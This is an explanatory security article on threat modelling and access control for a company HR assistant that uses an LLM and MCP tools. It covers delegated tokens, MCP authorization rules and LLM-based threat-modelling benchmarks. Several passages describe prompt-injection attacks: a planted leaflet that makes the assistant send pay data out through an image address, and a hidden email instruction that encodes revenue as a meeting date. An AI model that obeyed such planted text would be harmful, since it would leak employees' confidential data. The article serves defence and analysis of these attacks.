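OWASP's ten risks do not include missing authentication as a category, so a method could have covered all of them without finding F5. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues analysed only the processes that used generative AI and the flows attached to them. Applied to the HR assistant, that restriction would leave out F6, because neither the SQL tool nor the data lake contains a model.

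A 2025 study by Mbaka and colleagues found that written descriptions of a system and its threats were sometimes more useful than data flow diagrams for judging whether an analysis was complete. This gives some support for keeping a flow table beside the diagram.

### Can a language model do the review?

Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) tested ThreMoLIA, a tool they built on OpenAI's GPT-5, in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*. They ran it on two deliberately insecure applications and used the 70 known flaws as reference answers. One application runs on Microsoft's cloud, and the other is a banking application with an AI support chat. The tool received diagrams and descriptions but not the list of flaws.

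In its best runs, ThreMoLIA covered 65 of the 70 flaws, compared with 39 for Microsoft's rule-based threat modelling tool. ThreMoLIA covered all nine authentication and authorization flaws in the bank. Microsoft's tool missed all ten of the bank's AI flaws. In the cloud application, it also missed an insecure direct object reference, the type of flaw that exposed McHire's applicants.

The results are impressive, but the test did not penalise false alarms, so a tool that listed every conceivable threat would have scored 70 out of 70. Adamov and colleagues also counted a flaw as covered if a threat described either the flaw or a condition that would let someone exploit it. A broad warning about weak authentication could therefore cover several flaws, even if a developer could not tell from it which connection to fix.

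*ACSE-Eval* by Munshi, Pathak and colleagues (2025) shows the effect of a loose measure. It tested six language models on 100 designs for Amazon's cloud and compared their threat models with those by security engineers. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 recovered up to 98.7% of the STRIDE categories in the engineers' versions, but at most 39.1% of the codes for specific weaknesses.

There are only six STRIDE categories, and a model that listed all of them every time would score 100%. The lower figure is closer to what a developer needs, since missing authentication (CWE-306) and missing authorization (CWE-862) require different repairs. It may understate the models' performance a little, because a model could describe the right fault but give the CWE code for a related one. Munshi and colleagues don't report a separate result for CWE-306.

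*A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) examined 56 threat models that six tools produced for two systems with biometric authentication. The tools did poorly compared with both novices and experts, and were especially weak on the threats that experts identified.

The reference answers probably explain part of the difference from ThreMoLIA's results. Insecure practice applications tend to contain well-known flaws, whereas an expert's list may include threats that depend on how one particular system works. The models tested in *ACSE-Eval* also date from mid-2025 or earlier, and current ones may well do better.

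Grading is also difficult. *ThreatForest* (2026), which describes an attack-tree generator, warns that a language model grading another model's output can share its blind spots. If both models overlook the question of who checks the caller on F5, the omission won't lower the score. People can also be too easily satisfied. The Shostack + Friends Blog criticised a threat model written by a language model, which appeared in a technology magazine in 2026, as "exactly credible enough to convince a non-expert". That is one expert's opinion of one answer, but it's a good reason to check each row that a model fills in against the system itself.

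A tool can also start from the program's code. *ACaM* (2026) combines a language model with static analysis, which examines code without running it, to work out what an AI agent can do. The researchers planted chains of weaknesses in 14 versions of AI agents and measured how much of each chain the tool reconstructed. A language model alone missed 40% of the facts in the chains, while the combination missed 7%. This suggests that a company should give an automated reviewer the code as well as the diagram where possible.

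### What the drawing cannot show

A design review examines the system the team meant to build. If the company fixes F5 by making the SQL tool require a key, the drawing and the flow table will be correct, but the connection could become open again in several ways.

| What happens after the review | What would reveal it |
|---|---|
| A developer adds an endpoint to the SQL tool for a finance dashboard and forgets the key check | A comparison of the flow table with the endpoints on the running system |
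| An engineer turns off the key check to investigate a fault and forgets to turn it back on | A comparison of the live settings with the design, or a request without a key |
| The tool restarts without its stored key, and its code then accepts an empty key as a match | A code review, or a request with an empty key after such a restart |

The Dutch cybersecurity centre, NCSC (2025), treats threat modelling as one of several security activities, including code analysis and penetration testing, and notes that small teams now change software in fast cycles. Such changes also limit what the benchmarks can show. Munshi and colleagues acknowledge that their 100 designs are fixed snapshots, so a good score doesn't show that a model would notice a connection added last week.

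McKinsey's assistant Lilli had one fault that an inventory of endpoints would probably have caught and another that required closer inspection. A list of every endpoint and who verified its callers would have shown that 22 required no credentials. Some may have been open for a good reason, but it's hard to think of one for an endpoint that wrote to the production database.

The SQL injection flaw would not have appeared in that list. A diagram would show the connection as an arrow carrying search queries to a database, but not how the program built its SQL commands. To find the flaw, someone had to read the code or send unusual requests, and even testing could miss it. CodeWall says that the standard scanner ZAP did not detect it, and that McKinsey's own scanners had found no issues in more than two years of operation.

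CodeWall doesn't say whether McKinsey had ever made a threat model of Lilli. The case therefore shows what a review could have found, but it isn't evidence that a review failed.

### Is threat modelling just a checklist?

STRIDE covers the same six threats every time, so a sceptic might say that a company could give its developers the list and skip the diagrams and meetings. This argument has some merit. Nagaraja and Bahsi, who used STRIDE on a medical assistant, complain that the threats such methods produce are usually "abstract and vague". A developer following a simple rule that every service must authenticate its callers would also find F5 without a diagram.

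But a reminder isn't always enough. The third-year students were explicitly told to deal with authentication and still assumed it was there. They became specific only after they had worked through the system piece by piece, although the catalogue they used was itself a long checklist and may have helped. The fault on F8 is a stronger example of what the drawing adds, because a reviewer working from a list of authentication faults would have no reason to examine a job that authenticates correctly.

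How a team writes up a threat also matters. Verreydt, Van Landuyt and Raciti, in *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions*, want a description to fit the particular system, identify the design flaw, propose a repair and explain why the threat matters. "An attacker could impersonate a component" would be true of almost any system, and a threat model full of such sentences is little more than a checklist. A developer can do more with "any machine on the company network can read 192,000 pay records through the SQL tool, so the tool should require a key that only the orchestrator holds".

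### How often do companies have these faults?

No one knows how common each fault is inside companies. Almost all published cases come from someone who found a problem, and reviews that find nothing are rarely published. Companies also have little reason to announce that they found an open payroll connection and closed it before launch. Without a count of all reviews, including the unpublished ones, the known cases can't be used to calculate how often each fault occurs.

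Many of the cases also come from firms that sell security testing, which naturally publish their most striking results. These firms choose their targets selectively too. CodeWall says its agent suggested McKinsey partly because the consultancy had a public policy for reporting vulnerabilities. Companies without such a policy may be less secure but less likely to appear in a published case, because testers are less sure they have permission to test them.

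The scans of MCP servers do have a total, but it covers only servers that anyone on the internet can reach. The experiments can't show how common missing authentication is in companies' assistants, because researchers chose the systems and, in some cases, planted the flaws. An estimate would require someone to review a random sample of those assistants by the same method and publish every result, including those where no flaw was found.

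Until then, the published record probably overrepresents dramatic faults and those that outsiders can find, and underrepresents faults like the one on F8. An employee who asks about pay and receives a passage from the managers' salary guide may not know that the assistant should have withheld it.

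## Which controls close the gaps, and what do they leave open?

The HR assistant's faults need different fixes. A certificate on F5 identifies the calling program but not the employee who asked. A token that identifies the employee has no effect on instructions an outsider has planted in a document.

| Fault | Where | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| The receiver cannot tell who is calling | F5 | A credential for each program |
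| The receiver knows the program but not the employee | F4, F6 | A delegated token, with access rules in the data store |
| The receiver accepts an employee number without proof | F7 | The employee's identity, taken from a verified token |
| The index has lost the documents' permissions | F8 | Permissions copied with the text and applied before retrieval |
| Planted text causes a permitted request | F8, F4, F3, F6 | Information-flow control |

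### A credential for every program

Mutual TLS lets the SQL tool verify who is calling, which ordinary TLS doesn't, because both sides present certificates. The company's own certificate authority signs the orchestrator's certificate, which contains the orchestrator's name and public key. When the orchestrator connects, it signs part of the exchange to prove that it holds the matching private key. The SQL tool verifies both signatures, then checks that the name is on its list of permitted callers.

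That last check is easy to leave out. The company's careers site may have a certificate from the same authority, so a tool that accepted any valid company certificate could let the careers site query payroll.

Someone also has to issue and renew the certificates, and a key left in a configuration file for years is likely to leak. With workload identities, the platform that runs the company's software does much of this work. It confirms which program it has started, gives that program a short-lived credential and replaces the credential automatically. The managed identities in Microsoft's Retail-mart plan work similarly.

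The company could instead remove the network connection by having the orchestrator start the SQL tool as a subprocess on the same machine, so that other machines couldn't call it. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the current MCP specification, tells local servers like this to take credentials from their environment instead of following its OAuth rules. However, no other application could share the tool.

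Either repair would stop a stranger from reading payroll through F5. Neither would tell the data lake which employee had asked.

### Exchanging a login for a delegated token

RFC 8693, the token exchange standard by Jones and colleagues, provides a way to carry the employee's identity to the data lake. If a manager asks about overtime, the exchange could work like this:

1. The manager signs in, and the company's authorization server issues a token for use at the orchestrator. It arrives over F2.
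2. The model requests the SQL tool. The orchestrator sends the manager's token to the authorization server, along with its own credential, the name of the SQL tool and the access it wants, such as "read pay".
3. The authorization server verifies the token and the credential. If company policy lets the orchestrator act for this manager at the SQL tool, the server issues a new, short-lived token for that purpose.
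4. The orchestrator sends the query and the new token over F5, and the SQL tool verifies the token.
5. The SQL tool exchanges this token for another one that works only at the data lake, and sends it with the query over F6.
6. The data lake verifies the token and reads the manager's identity from it.

Jones and colleagues give an example like step 5, in which a server exchanges a token it has received for one it can use at a backend service. The new token in their example lasts one minute.

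The orchestrator's own credential in step 2 matters because the standard doesn't oblige an authorization server to require one. Jones and colleagues warn that, without that requirement, anyone who stole a token could exchange it for others.

A program can also easily request too much access, because a token requested for several kinds of access at several systems grants every combination. Suppose the orchestrator requests "read" and "change" for both the data lake and the HR system. The token then carries four rights, including the right to change payroll data in the data lake, which the assistant never needs. Using separate tokens avoids this.

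The program can include a token identifying itself in the exchange, and the authorization server may then issue a token that names both the program and the user. This is worth doing for the HR assistant, because the data lake's log would then distinguish the manager's own queries from those the assistant made for the manager. But the standards do not yet provide a consistent way to record both identities. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a common format for naming who is acting for whom across different types of token. It is one person's draft, and the April version was due to expire on 1 November 2026.

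### Rules that the data lake enforces

Once the data lake can identify the person behind a query, an administrator can attach rules to the payroll table. A row rule adds a condition to every query, for example that each row must belong to that person or to someone who reports to them. A column rule might hide bank account numbers from everyone outside payroll. The data lake applies both rules to any SQL it receives, so the model can't leave them out.

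In the earlier overtime example, the model's query selected all 60 people in the logistics department when the manager had asked only about the team. With the row rule, the same query returns rows for only 11 people (the manager and the ten team members), so the manager gets a correct answer despite the model's mistake.

The row rule could cause a mistake if the manager asks for the department's average overtime. The data lake would average only 11 people's hours, and the assistant may present the result as the figure for all 60. The SQL tool should therefore report that a row rule limited the result.

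Managers might reasonably want department pay totals, but these can reveal what one person earns. If someone joins and nobody else's pay changes, the increase in the monthly total is the newcomer's pay. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes how an agent with access only to this week's calendar may see that a meeting repeats weekly and infer what happens next week. The paper's system, also called AC4A, enforces the permissions people set, but it cannot correct a permission that reveals more than its author intended. The paper calls access control "necessary but insufficient" for higher-level security.

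A rule can also lose some of its conditions on the way to the data lake. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey published in November, describe an agent that may send one particular summary to Alice. The system turns this into a general permission to send email. The mail service correctly accepts the credential, and the agent can now write to Bob. Zhou and Zhang express the requirement in set notation, which in simplified form is

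effects the credentials and checks allow ⊆ effects the approved policy allows.

Suppose the HR policy lets managers see their team's overtime but not their sick pay. If the token's only scope is "read pay" and the data lake restricts access by row but not by column, managers can see their team's sick pay too. A reviewer can test for this by requesting the sick pay column with a manager's token.

Snowflake, Databricks and Google's BigQuery already offer rules that restrict access by row and column. The Microsoft search service described earlier can filter results by SharePoint permissions, though its copies of those permissions can be out of date. Applying permissions before retrieval would keep the managers' salary guide from reaching the orchestrator when an ordinary employee asks about pay.

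Turning on these features isn't enough if the application still uses a shared account. A row rule that looks up the current user would find "SQL tool" on F6. Since the SQL tool has no payslips and no team, the query would return no rows, and a developer in a hurry might exempt the tool from the rule.

### Taking the employee's identity from the token

On F7, the HR system should take the caller's identity from a verified token, not from the employee number in the request. It may still need the number, but only to identify the record, such as when a manager approves someone else's leave. The HR system should then check whether the person in the token may see or change that record, so that an ordinary employee can't get into a colleague's record by changing 4417 to 4418.

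A token with a genuine signature may still have been meant for another system. Suppose employees also use a lunch-ordering app that receives tokens from the same authorization server. If the HR system accepted any valid token, a dishonest operator of the lunch app could use an employee's lunch token to read their HR record. The HR system therefore has to check that a trusted server issued the token, that nobody has altered it, that it hasn't expired, and that the server issued it for the HR system.

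The last of these is the audience check. In *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, Dissanayaka (2026) describes the corresponding fault, "audience confusion", as the default unless someone ties a token to one receiver. The check doesn't help if the employee's original sign-in was weak, as at ServiceNow, where an email address was enough to impersonate an administrator.

### What MCP requires

The HR assistant's SQL tool is an MCP server, so the company might expect the protocol to require these checks. Zhou and colleagues trace the authorization rules up to November 2025 in their study of MCP servers. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) calls the July 2026 specification the fifth release.

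| Release | Main changes to authorization |
|---|---|
| 5 November 2024 | No requirement for remote servers to authenticate callers |
| 26 March 2025 | First authorization rules, based on OAuth 2.1 |
| 18 June 2025 | Programs must name the server a token is for, and servers must check it |
| 25 November 2025 | Programs can request further access as they need it, and a web address becomes the preferred way to identify a program |
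| 28 July 2026 | Programs must check which authorization server replied, if the reply names one, and keep each server's credentials separate |

Authorization is still optional in MCP, so the SQL tool with no credentials on F5 could comply fully. The specification says a remote server that does support authorization "should" follow the MCP rules, which allows exceptions. Some of those rules are strict requirements.

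| Rule in the July 2026 release | Status |
|---|---|
| Supporting authorization at all | Optional |
| Sending the token with every request | Mandatory |
| Checking that the token is for this server | Mandatory |
| Passing a caller's token on to another system | Forbidden |
| Naming the authorization server in its reply | Recommended |
| Letting programs register themselves through the older OAuth method | Optional and deprecated |

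The ban on forwarding tokens prohibits the SQL tool from sending the manager's token to the data lake. Dissanayaka explains that each server should instead obtain its own credential for the next system. A developer could follow that advice and still recreate the fault on F6 by using a service account. The token exchange in step 5 satisfies the ban and keeps the manager's identity.

Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) describes a new check for programs that deal with several authorization servers. The program must record which server it started with and compare that with the name in the reply. This stops an attacker's server from getting a one-time code meant for another server. But the program can skip the check if the reply contains no name and the server never indicated that it would send one.

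The July release also deprecates the self-registration that let anyone register a program on most of the OAuth servers Zhou and colleagues tested, though self-registration will remain available for at least twelve months. In the preferred replacement, a program's identifier is a web address where the authorization server can read the program's description. Dissanayaka points out that this identifies the program but doesn't make it trustworthy, and the authorization server still has to decide whether to accept it.

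Two other changes could mislead a reviewer. Programs should now include their name in each request, but any caller can send any name. Servers that need to remember something between calls now issue a reference, which comes back as an ordinary tool argument. If the SQL tool used that reference to identify the employee, it would recreate the fault on F7.

Model Context Protocol (MCP) has an optional extension, *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, that lets a company's IT or security team set access to MCP servers through the company's existing identity provider, the service that handles staff sign-ins. Employees then no longer have to approve each server themselves. InfoQ (2026) reports that repeated approval requests had been a major complaint among companies. The extension is off by default, and support varies between applications.

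Under Model Context Protocol, servers that use the extension should identify employees by a stable identifier, but may fall back on an email address to find older accounts. This fallback is safer than ServiceNow's method because the address comes in a token from the company's identity provider. But if a company gives a former employee's address to a new employee, the server could link the new employee to the wrong account.

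### Where NIST's work stands

NIST has no finished guidance yet on identity for AI agents. Booth and colleagues asked in February whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only for one task, and how to issue, update and revoke its keys. Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference programme entry, reports that more than 600 formal responses followed and that NIST plans a demonstration project.

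*Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* is the project's page at the NCCoE, NIST's cybersecurity centre ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the page's term for AI). By mid-November 2026 the centre had released a summary of the responses and was taking further comments on a rolling basis, but had yet to publish a draft project description.

NIST has also published two posts on the subject, *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) in August and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) in October. Its work on tokens in general is further along. In September, it finalised guidelines to help organisations avoid exposing identity and access tokens to attackers (NIST, 2026). A company building an HR assistant now can use those guidelines and the OAuth standards, but it will have to make some agent-specific decisions before NIST does.

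### Following the data after someone has read it

Delegated tokens wouldn't stop the dental leaflet attack, because the employee is allowed to see the pay figures that the assistant fetches. Information-flow control adds rules about where data may go after it is fetched. Fides, one of the systems in Zhou and Zhang's survey, tracks who may receive a piece of data (confidentiality) and how far to trust its source (integrity).

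In the leaflet attack, the pay figures carry a label that allows only the employee to read them, and the leaflet carries one that allows all staff. Anything made from both gets the readers they have in common:

{employee} ∩ {all staff} = {employee}

It is also untrusted, because an outsider wrote part of the leaflet. When the model puts the pay figures into an image address, ordinary software checks the destination against the label. The attacker's server isn't a permitted reader, so the software removes the image before the answer reaches the browser.

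CaMeL, another system in the survey, separates planning from data processing. For a question about crowns, the plan might be to search the benefits documents and summarise the result. The leaflet's text can affect the summary, but it can't add a payroll query to the plan. CaMeL also tracks where values came from and checks them against a policy before each tool call.

These protections depend on someone labelling the data correctly, but an HR officer saved the leaflet in a folder that the nightly job might label as trusted. The software also has to check every route by which data can leave, including images in an answer. The protections depend on the rules for exceptions too, because every useful system has to release some restricted data or act on some untrusted text. CaMeL also treats the user's question as trusted, but in SearchLeak the question came from an attacker's link. A check on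 where the data goes might still help there, even though the plan was malicious.

The survey also includes LLMbda, which has computer-checked proofs about how much changes in protected data can affect what an outsider observes. The proofs hold within LLMbda's formal model, so they wouldn't cover a chat page that loads images through a route that model omits.

Bhatt and colleagues describe an attack that is harder to spot. Bob emails Alice to arrange a meeting and hides an instruction to look up a project's revenue in millions and use that number as the day of the meeting. Alice's assistant finds that the revenue is $7 million and drafts a reply proposing 7 May. Alice sees nothing wrong and sends it. They argue that the attack would work even against CaMeL, because the reply contains no visible revenue figure. Their own rule would keep the revenue out of the prompt, since Bob isn't allowed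 to see it.

A system that labelled everything the model wrote after reading the revenue would also restrict the date. But it would restrict harmless replies too, and employees would soon ask for exceptions.

The protection is expensive to run even when it works. *MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks on AgentDojo, a test of agents under prompt injection, and that almost no attacks succeeded. CaMeL used 2.8 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that models process, which largely determine the cost).

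Ma and colleagues propose a less demanding compromise. For each tool call, a language model answers five fixed questions, such as whether the user's request justifies the call's arguments, and a fixed set of rules then allows or blocks the call. In the dental leaflet example, the model should answer that a question about crowns doesn't justify a payroll query. None of the malicious tool calls in their tests went through. But the tests used ready-made attack texts, so an attacker who wrote one specifically to make the model answer the questions wrongly might succeed.

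Changes to records need a further safeguard. ServiceNow's agent asked for approval in the conversation the attacker controlled. The survey describes SUDP, a system in which the user approves an exact description of one operation, and a separate program holds the credentials and carries out only that operation. If the leaflet made the HR assistant request a change of bank details, the employee would see the new account number on a separate page and could refuse.

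### The HR assistant after the repairs

Five of the nine flows change. The employee's sign-in, the connection to the model provider and the orchestrator's write-only key for the log store can stay as they were.

| Flow | Credential after the repair | Whose identity the receiver can verify | Most it could return or change for an ordinary employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| F4: orchestrator → document index | Service identity and delegated token | The orchestrator and the employee | Documents that the employee may read |
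| F5: orchestrator → SQL tool | Certificate and delegated token | The orchestrator and the employee | 24 pay records, through F6 |
| F6: SQL tool → data lake | Certificate and delegated token | The SQL tool and the employee | 24 pay records |
| F7: orchestrator → HR system | Certificate and delegated token | The orchestrator and the employee | The employee's own record |
| F8: nightly job → document index | Service identity | The nightly job | Not applicable: the job writes documents with their permissions |

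The support engineers' connection to the logs still needs its own check.

Before the repairs, anyone who could send a query over F6 could in principle reach all 192,000 pay records, but access now depends on who sends the query.

| Person | Records within reach before | Records within reach after |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger on the company network | 192,000 | 0 |
| Ordinary employee | 192,000 | 24 |
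| Manager with ten team members | 192,000 | 264 |
| Payroll administrator | 192,000 | 192,000 |

Suppose the company has 7,180 ordinary employees, 800 managers with ten team members each, and 20 payroll administrators. Adding up the records each person can reach, with each record counted once for every person who can reach it, gives a rough measure of total exposure.

Before: 8,000 × 192,000 = 1,536,000,000

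After: 7,180 × 24 + 800 × 264 + 20 × 192,000 = 4,223,520

The total falls by 99.7%, but the 20 payroll administrators account for 3,840,000 of what remains, or 91%. Planted text that reaches one of them is far more useful to an attacker than text that reaches an ordinary employee.

The company can reduce the total further by giving the assistant less than the user's full rights. Payroll administrators already have a payroll system for their work, so the authorization server could issue the assistant a token that covers only each administrator's own 24 records. The total would fall to 384,000. The administrators would lose some convenience, and the company would have to decide whether that was acceptable.

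Someone who stole only the orchestrator's credential couldn't use it to read payroll, because an exchange also requires an employee's token. But an attacker who took over the running orchestrator could collect tokens as employees used it. If 300 ordinary employees asked questions that morning, the attacker could reach 7,200 records, at 24 records each. A single token from a payroll administrator with full rights would expose every payroll record.

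### Jobs with no employee present

The nightly job on F8 still needs its own identity, but the company can limit that identity to the HR folder and the index, and prevent the orchestrator from using it.

Scheduled reports are harder to secure because the user is away when they run. Suppose a manager wants an overtime summary on the first of every month. Jones and colleagues allow the authorization server to issue a refresh token, a longer-lived credential for obtaining new tokens without the user present. The orchestrator would then have to store it, and an attacker who stole the stored tokens wouldn't have to wait for anyone to sign in. The authorization server should also check the manager's current role each month, or the reports could continue after the manager changes jobs.

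### Systems that accept only a service account

An old HR system may not support delegated tokens. The company can put a gateway in front of it that verifies the employee's token, checks the request and then connects with the service account's password. The gateway must be the only way into the HR system, and the orchestrator must not have the password.

Putting the checks in the gateway protects the data less well than putting them inside the HR system, because the gateway has wide access and can itself become a confused deputy. A missing check in its code could expose every record. But the checks are all in one small program that the company can test thoroughly, much like the staged checks in Ahmed's experiment.

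If the data lake can't identify users yet, limiting what the shared account can read is a useful temporary fix. For example, if the assistant only needs pay records from the last three months, a restricted view of the table would leave 8,000 × 3 = 24,000 records readable, an eighth of the original number. An employee could still see a colleague's pay, so the restricted view doesn't replace a row rule.

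### Delay and withdrawn access

Every token exchange adds a delay. If each one took 50 milliseconds, a question that required five payroll queries and two exchanges per query would take an extra half second. The programs can avoid most of this delay by reusing tokens for a short time, but they have to store each employee's tokens separately.

Longer-lived tokens reduce the delay but keep working after the company withdraws someone's access. Jones and colleagues note that an exchange doesn't tightly link the old token to the new one, so cancelling the first may not cancel the second. If a manager loses access at 9:00 and the data lake can't check for cancellation, a one-hour token issued at 8:59 could keep working until 9:59, while a one-minute token would expire at about 9:00.

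Cancelling the token also doesn't remove data the assistant has already fetched. Zhou and Zhang point out that withdrawing access to a source blocks future reads, but that copies need their own controls. In the HR assistant, last week's salary figures may still be in the manager's conversation history, which the orchestrator sends to the model with each new question. The orchestrator should check the manager's access again before reusing the figures, or delete them after a short time.

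### Permissions that were already too broad

Even up-to-date permissions can be wrong. Bhatt and colleagues list incorrect permission lists among the problems their controls leave unsolved. They also cite a November 2024 news report about Microsoft Copilot customers who discovered that it could let them read HR documents and the chief executive's emails.

An assistant can reveal confidential files without breaking any access rule. Suppose someone in HR saved the salary-band guide five years ago in a folder that all staff can open, and nobody noticed because few people browse old HR folders. Even if the nightly job copies the folder's permissions correctly and the index correctly identifies each employee, the assistant will quote the guide to anyone who asks how the company sets pay. The company has to find the folder and change its permissions, preferably before it connects the assistant.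 It can start by searching the index for words such as "salary", "disciplinary" and "redundancy" from a test account with an ordinary employee's permissions.
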